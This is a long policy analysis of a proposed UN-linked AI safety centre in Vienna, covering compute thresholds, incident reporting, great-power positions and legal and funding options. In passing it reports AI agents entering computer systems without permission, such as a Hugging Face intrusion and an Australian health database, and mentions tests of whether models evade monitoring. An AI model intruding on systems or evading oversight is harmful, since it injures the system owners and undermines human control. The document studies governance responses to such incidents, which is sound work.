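| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |

All three rows lead to the same policy problem. Cutting the threshold to a tenth gains between one and two years, which is less time than the IAEA's founders needed to get from Eisenhower's speech to a treaty in force. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hardware improvements also increase the computing power available for the same money by about 1.3 times a year, so the cost of reaching a given ability falls even faster. The paper concludes that monitoring must either cover a lot of computing power from the start or keep expanding.

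In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with that threshold would have missed them when they were released. Before this disclosure, defenders of a fixed threshold had a good argument that it would at least catch the first model with a new ability, since the pioneers usually spend the most, and that governments would have some warning before cheaper imitations arrived.

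"Most" allows for exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's very largest models may well have exceeded the threshold. If so, the threshold would still have covered some frontier models, but nobody outside the company could have known which ones.

McCandlish said that a limit of 10²⁶ would overlook capable models and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. By the arithmetic above, that limit would also be out of date before a treaty could take effect.

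OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on the model itself instead of the effort behind it. Developers would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means a better model. Kaplan answered that loss misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and act as agents. For example, a limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, where o3 scored 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

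Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability scores after full training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies. This seems right, but it still relies on tests that models can recognise. Governments care about a model's abilities, which are hard to measure. Computing operations are fairly easy to count, but they are an increasingly poor guide to danger. The most workable rule for a centre would probably use a low computing threshold only to select models for testing, and base any further decisions on the test results. The founders could write a yearly revision of the threshold into the rules, so that states need not renegotiate it each time.

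### Incident reports

Incident reporting avoids most of these difficulties. The centre would be examining events that had already happened, so it would not have to predict what a model might do, and it would not need access to the model or the chips. When Accascina wrote in July, there was no shared system for reporting incidents across borders.

There is broad demand for a system for reporting AI incidents. At the Security Council meeting in September, Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report it. Altman wanted fast reporting and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July incident, went furthest, suggesting that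 companies should have to share the full step-by-step record of what an agent did, Xinhua reported.

A trace would be far more useful to defenders than a summary, because they could see which security hole the agent used and check whether they have the same one. It would be just as useful to attackers, so the centre could do what software companies do when they find a security hole, which is to tell those at risk first and publish the details once they have had time to fix it.

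It would be safer to define an incident by what happened, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without the owner's permission, whatever the size of the model. If only models above a computing threshold counted, the best-known incident of the year might have gone unreported, as McCandlish's example suggests. The duty to report should also cover government testers. AISI published a report on its own July incident and then, in October, an analysis of why the model had acted as it did, which is a good practice for a centre to adopt.

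An incident can be reported only if somebody notices it. In the cases that became known this summer, detection took several days at best and sometimes weeks or months, according to Transformer. Even with a strict deadline, such as 72 hours after discovery, the centre could therefore learn of an attack months after it happened. Incident totals would also be misleading, because a company that searches its records carefully will find and report more incidents than one that hardly looks. The centre should therefore not publish the totals as a ranking.

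## Could the centre work without the United States and China?

Without the United States and China, the Vienna centre could still collect incident reports, test published models and train officials, but it could not verify what happens inside the leading laboratories, nearly all of which are in those two countries. The US government has rejected global governance of AI outright. China wants the UN to take a leading role, but it has also founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai. Neither government appears to have commented publicly on Austria's offer, so their statements about international control in September, a month before the offer, are the best guide to their likely reactions.

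### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and used it to convene ministers on AI and international security. The meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as de Mooij points out in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council deals with threats to peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged on its agenda. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which they could use for harm as well as good. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics.

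President Donald Trump had set out the American position in the General Assembly a day earlier. He rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and described AI as a race with China that the United States was leading "by a lot", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all", but said the government would keep watch and use its existing law enforcement powers where necessary. He asked the world to call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it "sound fake". American officials now use that word, or "SI", for all AI, whereas researchers normally reserve it for AI far more capable than any human.

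Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the policy to the Council. He accepted that the technology was advancing fast but saw this as no reason to pause it or "constrain it with new global governance structures" (News, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). He said that Americans' elected representatives would make rules for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. He also said that his government already worked with the companies to test new models and had set up clearing houses to coordinate fixes for security holes. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he wanted other governments to build their own expertise and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practice.

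This policy predates the Call. Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" at a summit in New Delhi in February, complaining of "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). But the White House does not oppose all oversight. In their autumn accord with Trump, American companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. Trump then created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's dealings with the industry, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports.

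Kratsios objected above all to a global regulator, and Pröll has since promised that the centre would bring no new regulation. A centre that compared testing methods and trained officials would come close to the exchange of best practice Kratsios accepts. But he also told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". Starting with open sources and voluntary reports in the hope of adding compulsory declarations later would be such a drift. Austria may therefore have to choose between a narrow mandate that the United States could tolerate and one designed to grow.

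Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, took nearly the opposite position. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries and an early framework on which most states could agree, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech. He also called for emergency response and cooperation across borders. Much of the speech was aimed at the United States. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, and objected to cliques that force other countries to take sides, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

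Fu's support for the UN helps Austria, because its planned centre would be open to all regions and so suits the UN better than a club of like-minded governments would. His support also requires little of China. Most of his complaints concerned American policy, such as pressure on other countries over whose technology they buy, and neither report mentions an offer to let foreigners test unreleased Chinese models.

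China also has a rival institution to promote. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, a year after Beijing proposed it. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is independent of the UN, although its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are broad and include cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua does not mention testing or inspections.

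Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping had launched in 2023. In September, Fu described WAICO as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. China would therefore have little reason to help Austria set up a second one, unless the Vienna centre did something that WAICO in Shanghai did not. Kazakhstan has signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement, so governments do not have to choose between the two.

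Britain and France are closer to Austria's view. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the French company Mistral is Europe's best-known model developer. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments "cannot outsource to private companies" the duty to protect their people. He called for rigorous testing, enough transparency for governments to see what companies are doing, and stronger defences against the incidents that still happen. He also said he was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards" and promised to put AI at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted an international framework to regulate AI.

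Neither the United States nor China had signed the Call on the eve of the meeting, and it is unclear whether either signed over the following month. Britain has less need of a new institution than most countries, since it already has AISI and a G20 presidency.

### What the companies asked for

Altman and Amodei went further than their own government. Both asked for a global body to set standards, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek site retelling a Wall Street Journal report. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe and under control. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier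 models and verify one another's commitments, Xinhua reported. This proposal is close to the Call's third demand.

The industry is divided, however. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an American standards body modelled on Finra, the US financial industry's self-regulator for brokers. Developers would voluntarily submit models for evaluation up to 30 days before release, and international standards could follow. Some officials in the Trump administration liked the idea. According to Reporter.gr, it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk told the president they opposed it.

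A centre in Vienna could probably count on some cooperation from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have commercial reasons to want common standards, because these would also apply to competitors who spend less on safety. But if three executives could stop a voluntary American body, they could presumably also turn the White House against an international one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

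The United States rejects global arrangements but has been negotiating directly with China. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI as part of their September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Around the same time, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents.

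Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. By the end of the summit, the two governments had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions of the agreement. They are almost identical, but the White House writes "SI" where the Chinese government writes "AI". According to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the American term.

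Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said that AI had taken up little of the talks and that he would not share American advances, because a country that is far ahead does not want to. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, citing the Russian broadcaster RT, adds that the conversation about AI was mostly about the technology's new name.

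In November, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But by 17 November neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again that week in Shenzhen. After the trip, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

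Trump also said after the meeting that both leaders wanted regulations, Fox News reported. At the Shenzhen summit, however, he had repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies. Rivalry continued throughout, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

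These talks are somewhat encouraging for Austria because Washington and Beijing will evidently discuss model testing and incident warnings, two of the most plausible tasks for a Vienna centre. But they prefer to discuss them alone, and if they had a working channel of their own, they would not need Vienna to warn each other. Other governments would gain nothing from that channel. Australia has no place in it, even though an American company's agent entered an Australian health database. A Vienna centre could serve the countries that the two powers leave out, and either power could later pass on warnings through it without joining.

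### What the centre could inspect

The Wall Street Journal reported that many analysts doubt a global standards body would achieve much without American and Chinese support. The countries pushing for controls mostly use AI that others have built, so if they inspected one another, they would find few of the models that people fear.

For the verification of training runs, this argument is correct, because AI inspectors would need a state's consent just as the IAEA's do.

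The argument is too strong when applied to testing, because the centre could seek agreements with American companies like those AISI has. But Washington could end such agreements. AISI has some protection because it works "hand in glove with the United States", in Miliband's words, which would not be true of a UN body that the White House disapproved of. Washington's move against foreign users of Anthropic's models in June showed that it is prepared to cut off access.

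If neither country joined, the centre would in some ways find Chinese models easier to test than American ones, which it could examine only by invitation. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the centre could run these models on its own computers without asking anyone. Fu and Delangue of Hugging Face both encouraged open-source AI in the Council. Tests of published models would come too late to warn governments before release, but a competent test in the first week would still help them.

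Incident reporting depends least on the United States and China, because victims as well as developers can file reports. When an AI agent breaks into the computers of a hospital in Norway or a ministry in Kenya, the evidence is on those computers and subject to that country's laws. The centre could compare reports from several countries and notice that the same model was involved, even if its developer reported nothing.

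### What the middle powers hold

Governments without frontier models have things that the models' developers want, such as markets, chip-making equipment, sites for data centres and skilled people. Each gives these governments some influence, but less than the people who cite it tend to assume.

The European market is the most useful of these. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can in certain cases demand access to a general-purpose model sold in the EU to evaluate it, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. In principle, the Commission could give this work to the Vienna centre, and companies could not simply refuse the centre access while they sold in Europe.

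The EU has tried once before to use its market against both powers at once, and it backed down. In 2012 it began to charge airlines, including foreign ones, for their emissions on flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the American government to do the same. The EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights before the year's bills fell due. European pressure still helped bring about an international agreement. In 2016 the civil aviation agency ICAO adopted a worldwide scheme, which was weaker than the European one but included far more countries. A company with a frontier model, unlike an airline that flies to Europe, can also keep its newest product out of the European market.

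Chip-making equipment looks like a stronger source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors. The Dutch and German governments have both signed the Call. But the Netherlands has used this power mainly at America's request. In 2019, under American pressure, it withheld a licence to export ASML's best machines to China. Using this power against the United States would be much harder, because ASML builds part of each machine's light source in California. Dutch ministers would also be risking their country's most valuable company for an institution that does not yet exist.

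Sites for data centres are easier to replace. Norway has cheap hydropower, and the United Arab Emirates is building a very large AI campus with American companies. Both could make inspections a condition of a building permit. But the data centres' chips come from American suppliers, and the US government decides who may have them. Its November rule also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A host that made too many demands might lose the project to a neighbour.

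The most encouraging precedent is for attracting talent. In 1954 twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, without the United States or the Soviet Union. Many European physicists had left for America by then. CERN eventually attracted large numbers of American physicists because it had a machine that nobody else had, and the United States paid more than $500 million towards its largest accelerator without becoming a member. An AI centre could offer researchers independence and confidential data from many governments, but it could hardly offer more computing power than AI companies. One of those companies, OpenAI, already employs Steinberger, the Austrian whom Stocker and Pröll met in October.

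The middle powers would have more influence if they combined these assets. The EU could ask for access to models, the Netherlands and Germany could make sure that American negotiators took the request seriously, and Norway could let the centre test inspection methods in a data centre on its territory. So far they have agreed only to explore creating an institution.

### Starting without the great powers

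The Mine Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for Austria's situation, and it involved several of the same countries. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to conclude a ban on anti-personnel landmines within about a year, because the established disarmament talks had stalled. Austria wrote the first draft, and Norway hosted the final negotiations. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

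The treaty nevertheless achieved a good deal. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and most countries stopped producing them. The United States also ended production, although in 2024 it supplied Ukraine with mines from its stocks. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, five members that border Russia or Belarus decided they needed mines. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland is one of the two countries that launched the Call.

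A coalition of small and medium-sized states can therefore write a treaty quickly and keep it going for decades. But the landmine ban worked mainly because its members had mines to destroy. Most signatories of the Call have no frontier models to give up, so they would have to influence other countries' behaviour from the start.

The International Criminal Court shows how a great power may respond to an international body it has not joined. The court opened in The Hague in 2002 without the United States, Russia or China. It claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, even by citizens of countries that have not joined. The United States has repeatedly imposed sanctions on the court's officials, including judges since 2025. An AI centre that only published test results would be less provocative, but a finding that an American model was dangerous could still cost a company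 billions. The centre would also depend on American chips, and probably on American cloud services and banks. Its founders should make sure that it can keep working if it loses any of these.

Supporters of an early start can reply that great powers sometimes join late. France and China stayed outside the NPT when it took effect in 1970, and both joined in 1992. The Soviet Union joined ICAO in 1970, 23 years after the agency began work. Because the treaty and the agency already existed, these governments could join without anyone having to negotiate them again. But the United States had belonged to both from the beginning, and the other powers still took more than 20 years to join. Frontier AI will have changed greatly after a delay that long.

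American policy could turn sooner, since a new president takes office in January 2029. Some members of Congress want much stricter rules than the Call's signatories do, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. If Austria finished its concept in 2027 and partners needed a year or two to set up the centre, the centre could be operating around when a new administration reviewed its policy. A large incident could also change minds before then. In either case, governments would find it easier to join a centre with trained staff and tested methods than to design one in a crisis. This seems the best argument for starting without the great powers, provided the centre is useful to its first members in the meantime.

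### Carney's technology stability body

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has proposed a rival design, a global "technology stability" body to help set rules and limits for AI. He also discussed AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, while France was preparing the Security Council meeting. Carney has signed up to the Call as well. In Reporter.gr's retelling, Støre said that Carney answered his message within ten minutes with the words "Of course. We're in".

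The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It has no founding treaty and cannot give orders. Its members agree on standards, such as how much capital the largest banks must hold, then write them into their own laws and review one another's progress. If Carney has something similar in mind for AI, governments could set it up within months, and national regulators would keep the real power. Kratsios might find that easier to accept than a UN institution.

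The financial board is influential because its members, which include the United States, China and every other large financial centre, supervise the most important banks. A technology board made up of the Call's signatories would supervise very few of the most important companies, so Carney's design has the same weakness as Austria's. Britain's G20 presidency might offer a way to involve both countries, since they are G20 members, but either could block a decision there.

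The two designs would also suit different countries. A board of regulators works best with a small number of experienced members, and it would probably leave out most of the 118 states that had not belonged to any earlier AI initiative. A UN centre could admit them all, but its members would find it harder to agree on anything strict. The two could divide the work, with the board agreeing on rules and the centre supplying the test results. Austria and Canada, which both support the Call, could settle this division in the expert talks that Stubb and Støre announced in October, before either asks other governments for money and staff.

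## Is a new body needed, and how could it be created and paid for?

Austria presented its offer to leaders who had not yet agreed they wanted a new institution. At the same online meeting on 28 October, Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister and one of the Call's first signatories, advised them to begin with practical steps "rather than seek to establish an elaborate new international architecture from the outset", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. His case is good where other bodies already do the work, especially on standards, but weaker for confidential warnings and for testing on behalf of countries without their own testers.

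### Singapore's smaller first step

Wong proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) summarises the remarks that the Singapore Prime Minister's Office published. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record, then look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports. They would try it before deciding whether a wider arrangement could work. Small groups of interested countries from different regions would lead the work on each subject.

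Wong argues that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses see the models fail in everyday use. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital tries to delete patient records and a technician stops it in time. Because nobody was harmed, the hospital may have no duty to tell anyone, although every other hospital with the same agent would want to know. Wong wants reports of such near misses too, with protection for security and business secrets. He pointed to aviation, where airlines and authorities study near misses as well as crashes.

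He also said that safeguards should build on existing efforts rather than duplicate them, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. His examples were the Scientific Panel and a scientific exchange that Singapore convenes and that has produced a list of AI safety research priorities.

Wong's government is open to new institutions. A month earlier his foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had told the General Assembly that states "must explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Such a convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and ways of cooperating, as The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* explains. States usually negotiate the detailed duties later. Balakrishnan added that the world might need an institution with some of the functions of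 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards, and of the IAEA, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

Singapore's objection is therefore about whether the pilot or the wider framework should come first. In a social media post after the meeting, Wong described the pilot as a way to build confidence "before moving towards a wider framework", according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The order matters a good deal, though, since states signed the framework convention on climate change in 1992 and the first binding limits on emissions under it took effect in 2005.

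Stubb and Støre have not chosen between the two approaches. They promised expert talks in their joint statement but gave no timetable, and EconoTimes points out that they did not say anyone had accepted the pilot.

### Which jobs are already taken

Standards are the most crowded field. The ITU, a UN agency in Geneva, has helped governments and companies agree on technical standards since the age of the telegraph, and it now writes some for AI. The International Organization for Standardization, also in Geneva, has a committee for AI standards. If the Vienna centre wrote general AI standards, this is the area where established bodies could most easily question the need for it. It would do better to specialise in methods for testing frontier models and pass them to the standards bodies.

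Several governments already work together on testing AI models. In November 2024, nine countries, including Kenya and Singapore, and the European Commission founded a network of AI safety institutes. Its members try out test methods on the same models and compare the results. They take part as equals, but a country needs some testers of its own to benefit much.

Bilateral agreements allow closer cooperation. Besides the exchange between AI institutes, the November statement between Britain and Norway covers shared computing hardware and the development of military AI, and it involves both countries' national cybersecurity agencies, according to the Cabinet Office. A UN centre open to Russia and China could not combine all of this in one agreement. But bilateral agreements depend on existing trust, and they do not create a worldwide system, since linking every pair of the UN's 193 members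 would take 18,528 of them.

More work on incident reporting already exists than Wong's proposal might suggest. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, he pointed to the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary G7 code for AI developers, and to an emerging reporting framework from the Global Partnership on AI. The OECD also keeps a public database of AI incidents compiled from news reports. Since Wong himself advises against duplication, he could reasonably start with the OECD's categories.

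The newest arrangement follows an online meeting of governments and companies that French President Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed a common text afterwards. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and results that are not sensitive will go into a public directory. The French presidency named no start date or penalties. Besides leading this initiative, France has joined the Call since September.

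Four jobs remain that nobody does for the world as a whole:

- testing a model at the request of a government that has no institute;
- receiving confidential incident reports from any country and warning the others;
- calling states together when a model crosses a capability threshold;
- verifying what states and companies have promised.

The last two will have to wait because states haven't agreed on a threshold, or on a promise precise enough to check. A centre could start on the first two as soon as it had staff and a secure computer system. Wong's pilot would cover much of the second.

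### Why a pilot may not be enough

Balakrishnan gave one of the best answers to Wong from the supporters of an institution. He argued that the UN is the only top-level institution with universal membership, and that a lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful role, whatever its models, money or weapons. A pilot among interested countries would naturally begin with those that have officials to spare. Countries that lack experts would again join later and work under categories that others had written.

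The second reason for a new body is practical. Somebody has to run the secure system, check who is asking for access, read reports even at weekends, and decide which ones justify a warning. Participants could share these duties for a year. After that they would want permanent staff, a budget and a legal agreement that stops courts from demanding the reports, which together would amount to a small institution.

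The aviation example supports Wong's opponents as much as it supports him. International rules on investigating air accidents rest on a 1944 treaty and ICAO, the agency the treaty created. ICAO's members must investigate serious accidents on their territory and report them.

The best-known system for reporting near misses is voluntary and national. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have sent confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and looks for patterns. The system's sponsors chose NASA because it does not regulate aviation and cannot punish anyone. The regulator waives most penalties for pilots who report an accidental breach of the rules within ten days. An AI centre without regulatory powers, as Pröll describes it, could do NASA's job fairly well. But national regulators would need to offer a similar waiver, because otherwise companies' lawyers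 would advise them not to report anything.

Austria could combine its offer with Wong's by volunteering to run the pilot. A dozen staff in Vienna might be enough for the first year, and the partners would learn whether anybody sends reports before paying for laboratories. Governments that dislike new institutions could take part without committing to one. Austria would give up some prestige, since a reporting desk would attract less attention than worldwide control of AI. A failed pilot would also weaken the case for the larger centre.

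### Five ways to found a centre

Austria has at least five legal routes to a centre "under the umbrella of the United Nations". The table gives an existing body for each, and two of the five have their seats in or near Vienna.

| Route | Example | Who had to agree | How long it took | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty creating an independent organisation | International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), Abu Dhabi | 25 states had to ratify | 17 months from signing to entry into force | Members on a fixed scale, plus donors |
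| Specialised agency of the UN | UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), Vienna | At least 80 states, then the UN | Six years from the adoption of its constitution to entry into force | Members on a fixed scale, plus donors for projects |
| Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly | UN Technology Bank for the poorest countries, Gebze, Türkiye | The General Assembly | 18 months from the resolution to the opening | Donors, including the host |
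| Research institute | International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), Laxenburg, near Vienna | Scientific bodies from 12 countries | Six years from the first proposal | Member organisations and research grants |
| National centre with UN endorsement | International Research Centre on AI, Ljubljana | Slovenia and UNESCO's General Conference | 16 months from approval to opening | Mainly Slovenia |

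None of these bodies can give orders to a state. A treaty can grant that power, but only over the countries that ratify it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must admit inspectors from its organisation in The Hague. That treaty took over a decade to negotiate and more than four years after signing to enter into force. To verify anything against a company's wishes, the Vienna centre would need a similar treaty or national laws with the same effect.

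An independent organisation without such powers can be set up quickly. Germany, Spain and Denmark pushed for IRENA because they thought existing energy bodies neglected wind and solar power. In January 2009, 75 states signed its founding treaty, which took effect 17 months later. The treaty required 25 ratifications but none from any particular country, so IRENA could start without China, which joined a few years later. The 17 months don't include the preparatory conferences of 2008 or a much longer German campaign, so Austria should expect its centre to take longer.

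A specialised agency is an independent organisation linked to the UN by a formal agreement. States first create the organisation by treaty, and it then signs the agreement with the UN, which the General Assembly has to approve. The agency becomes part of the UN system but gets no money from the UN's regular budget, since each agency collects its own contributions. This process can be slow. The General Assembly set up UNIDO as a subsidiary organ in 1966, states adopted a constitution to make it a separate agency in 1979, and the constitution took effect only in 1985. The United States, which had paid a quarter of UNIDO's budget, left at the end of 1996.

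During those 19 years, UNIDO had staff and projects in Vienna while governments argued about its status. This makes it an attractive precedent for a centre that would start small and gain powers later.

The General Assembly can create a subsidiary organ by majority vote, without a treaty or ratification by parliaments, but funding has to be arranged separately. The Technology Bank, which Türkiye offered to host, is the closest match to Austria's position. It took seven years to set up: states agreed to work towards such a bank in 2011, the Assembly adopted its charter in December 2016, and it opened in June 2018. Türkiye provided the premises and promised $2 million a year for five years.

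Making the centre a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly would give all 193 member states a say over it, including governments that run hacking operations, so companies would hesitate to hand it an unreleased model for testing. If the founders set up the centre by a separate treaty instead, they could decide who joins, who sees which findings and what happens to a member that leaks them.

A research institute can be set up almost entirely without governments. Scientific academies and similar bodies founded IIASA in 1972, including one each from the United States and the Soviet Union, so their governments did not have to sign a treaty with each other. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War then worked in Laxenburg on energy and the environment. The arrangement also helped the institute survive when the Reagan administration ended American government funding in 1982, because the American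 Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the American membership. An institute like this would suit the study of AI capabilities, which Pröll mentioned in November, but it would have no standing to call governments together or to receive their confidential reports.

The last route is the easiest, and Slovenia has already used it for AI. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, lends its name to centres that a member state sets up and finances, but it does not own them and is not liable for their debts. Slovenia's centre, in Ljubljana, was approved in November 2019 and opened in March 2021. Austria could set up something similar in Vienna almost by itself, but other governments would see it as an Austrian institute using the UN's name, and a frontier developer would have little reason to give the centre more than it gives AISI.

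The best choice depends on the centre's tasks, which is another reason for Austria to settle those first. A subsidiary organ with voluntary funding would be enough for incident reports, training and work on test methods. Tests of unreleased models would be safer in an independent organisation with a small founding membership. The founders could start with a subsidiary organ while they negotiate the independent organisation. UNIDO's members did much the same, but the transition took 19 years, and a faster one would be preferable.

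### Who would pay

International organisations receive two kinds of funding. Assessed contributions are compulsory shares that members pay on a fixed scale. Voluntary contributions are gifts, which a donor can tie to a particular project and stop at any time.

Assessed contributions are, in principle, steadier than voluntary ones. Under the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 per cent of the regular budget and China about 20 per cent. If a Vienna centre cost $20 million a year (a figure chosen only for illustration) and the regular budget covered it, the United States would owe $4.4 million and China about $4 million. Neither country was among the Call's first signatories, and the United States has told the Security Council that it rejects global governance of AI.

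The sum is only about 0.6 per cent of the UN's regular budget, but the UN is short of cash. At the end of 2025 member states owed it a record $1.57 billion in regular contributions, most of it owed by the United States. In January 2026 Guterres warned governments of "imminent financial collapse". He also complained about a rule that required the UN to credit unspent money back to its members, even when they had never paid that money in.

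The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 per cent less than the year before, and abolished more than 2,000 posts. These cuts came out of UN80, a reform programme that Guterres launched in March 2025 for the organisation's 80th anniversary. UN80 staff are looking for savings, outdated tasks and bodies that could merge. Guterres has proposed combining the UN's agency for women with its population fund, for example. Member states that have just voted to abolish posts in New York and Geneva will want a strong reason to create new ones in Vienna.

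Austria can get round this problem either by proposing a centre that takes nothing from the regular budget or by presenting the centre as a saving. To present it as a saving, Austria would have to propose moving some existing work on AI to Vienna, and the agencies that do the work now would object.

With voluntary funding, the centre could start sooner, and its supporters would not have to win over the largest contributors. The governments behind the Call include several of the world's most generous donors to the UN, such as Norway, Germany and the Netherlands. But donors change their minds after elections, and they prefer projects for which they get public credit, so few volunteer to fund routine work such as staffing an incident desk overnight. The founders could reduce the risk by asking for multi-year pledges before the centre opens and refusing to open it until they have a minimum sum.

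The centre's cost depends on whether it tests models. A reporting desk and a training programme might cost a few million euros a year. Britain gave AISI's forerunner an initial £100 million in 2023, and AISI tests models for only one government. A testing laboratory that served dozens would probably cost at least as much.

AI companies could also fund the centre, through fees or donations. Fees from drug manufacturers provide most of the European Medicines Agency's income, but a manufacturer must apply to the agency to sell certain medicines throughout the EU. An AI company that can decline to have its model tested will not pay for the test. Donations would be easier to obtain but would damage the centre's reputation, because any mild criticism of a donor's model would raise suspicion.

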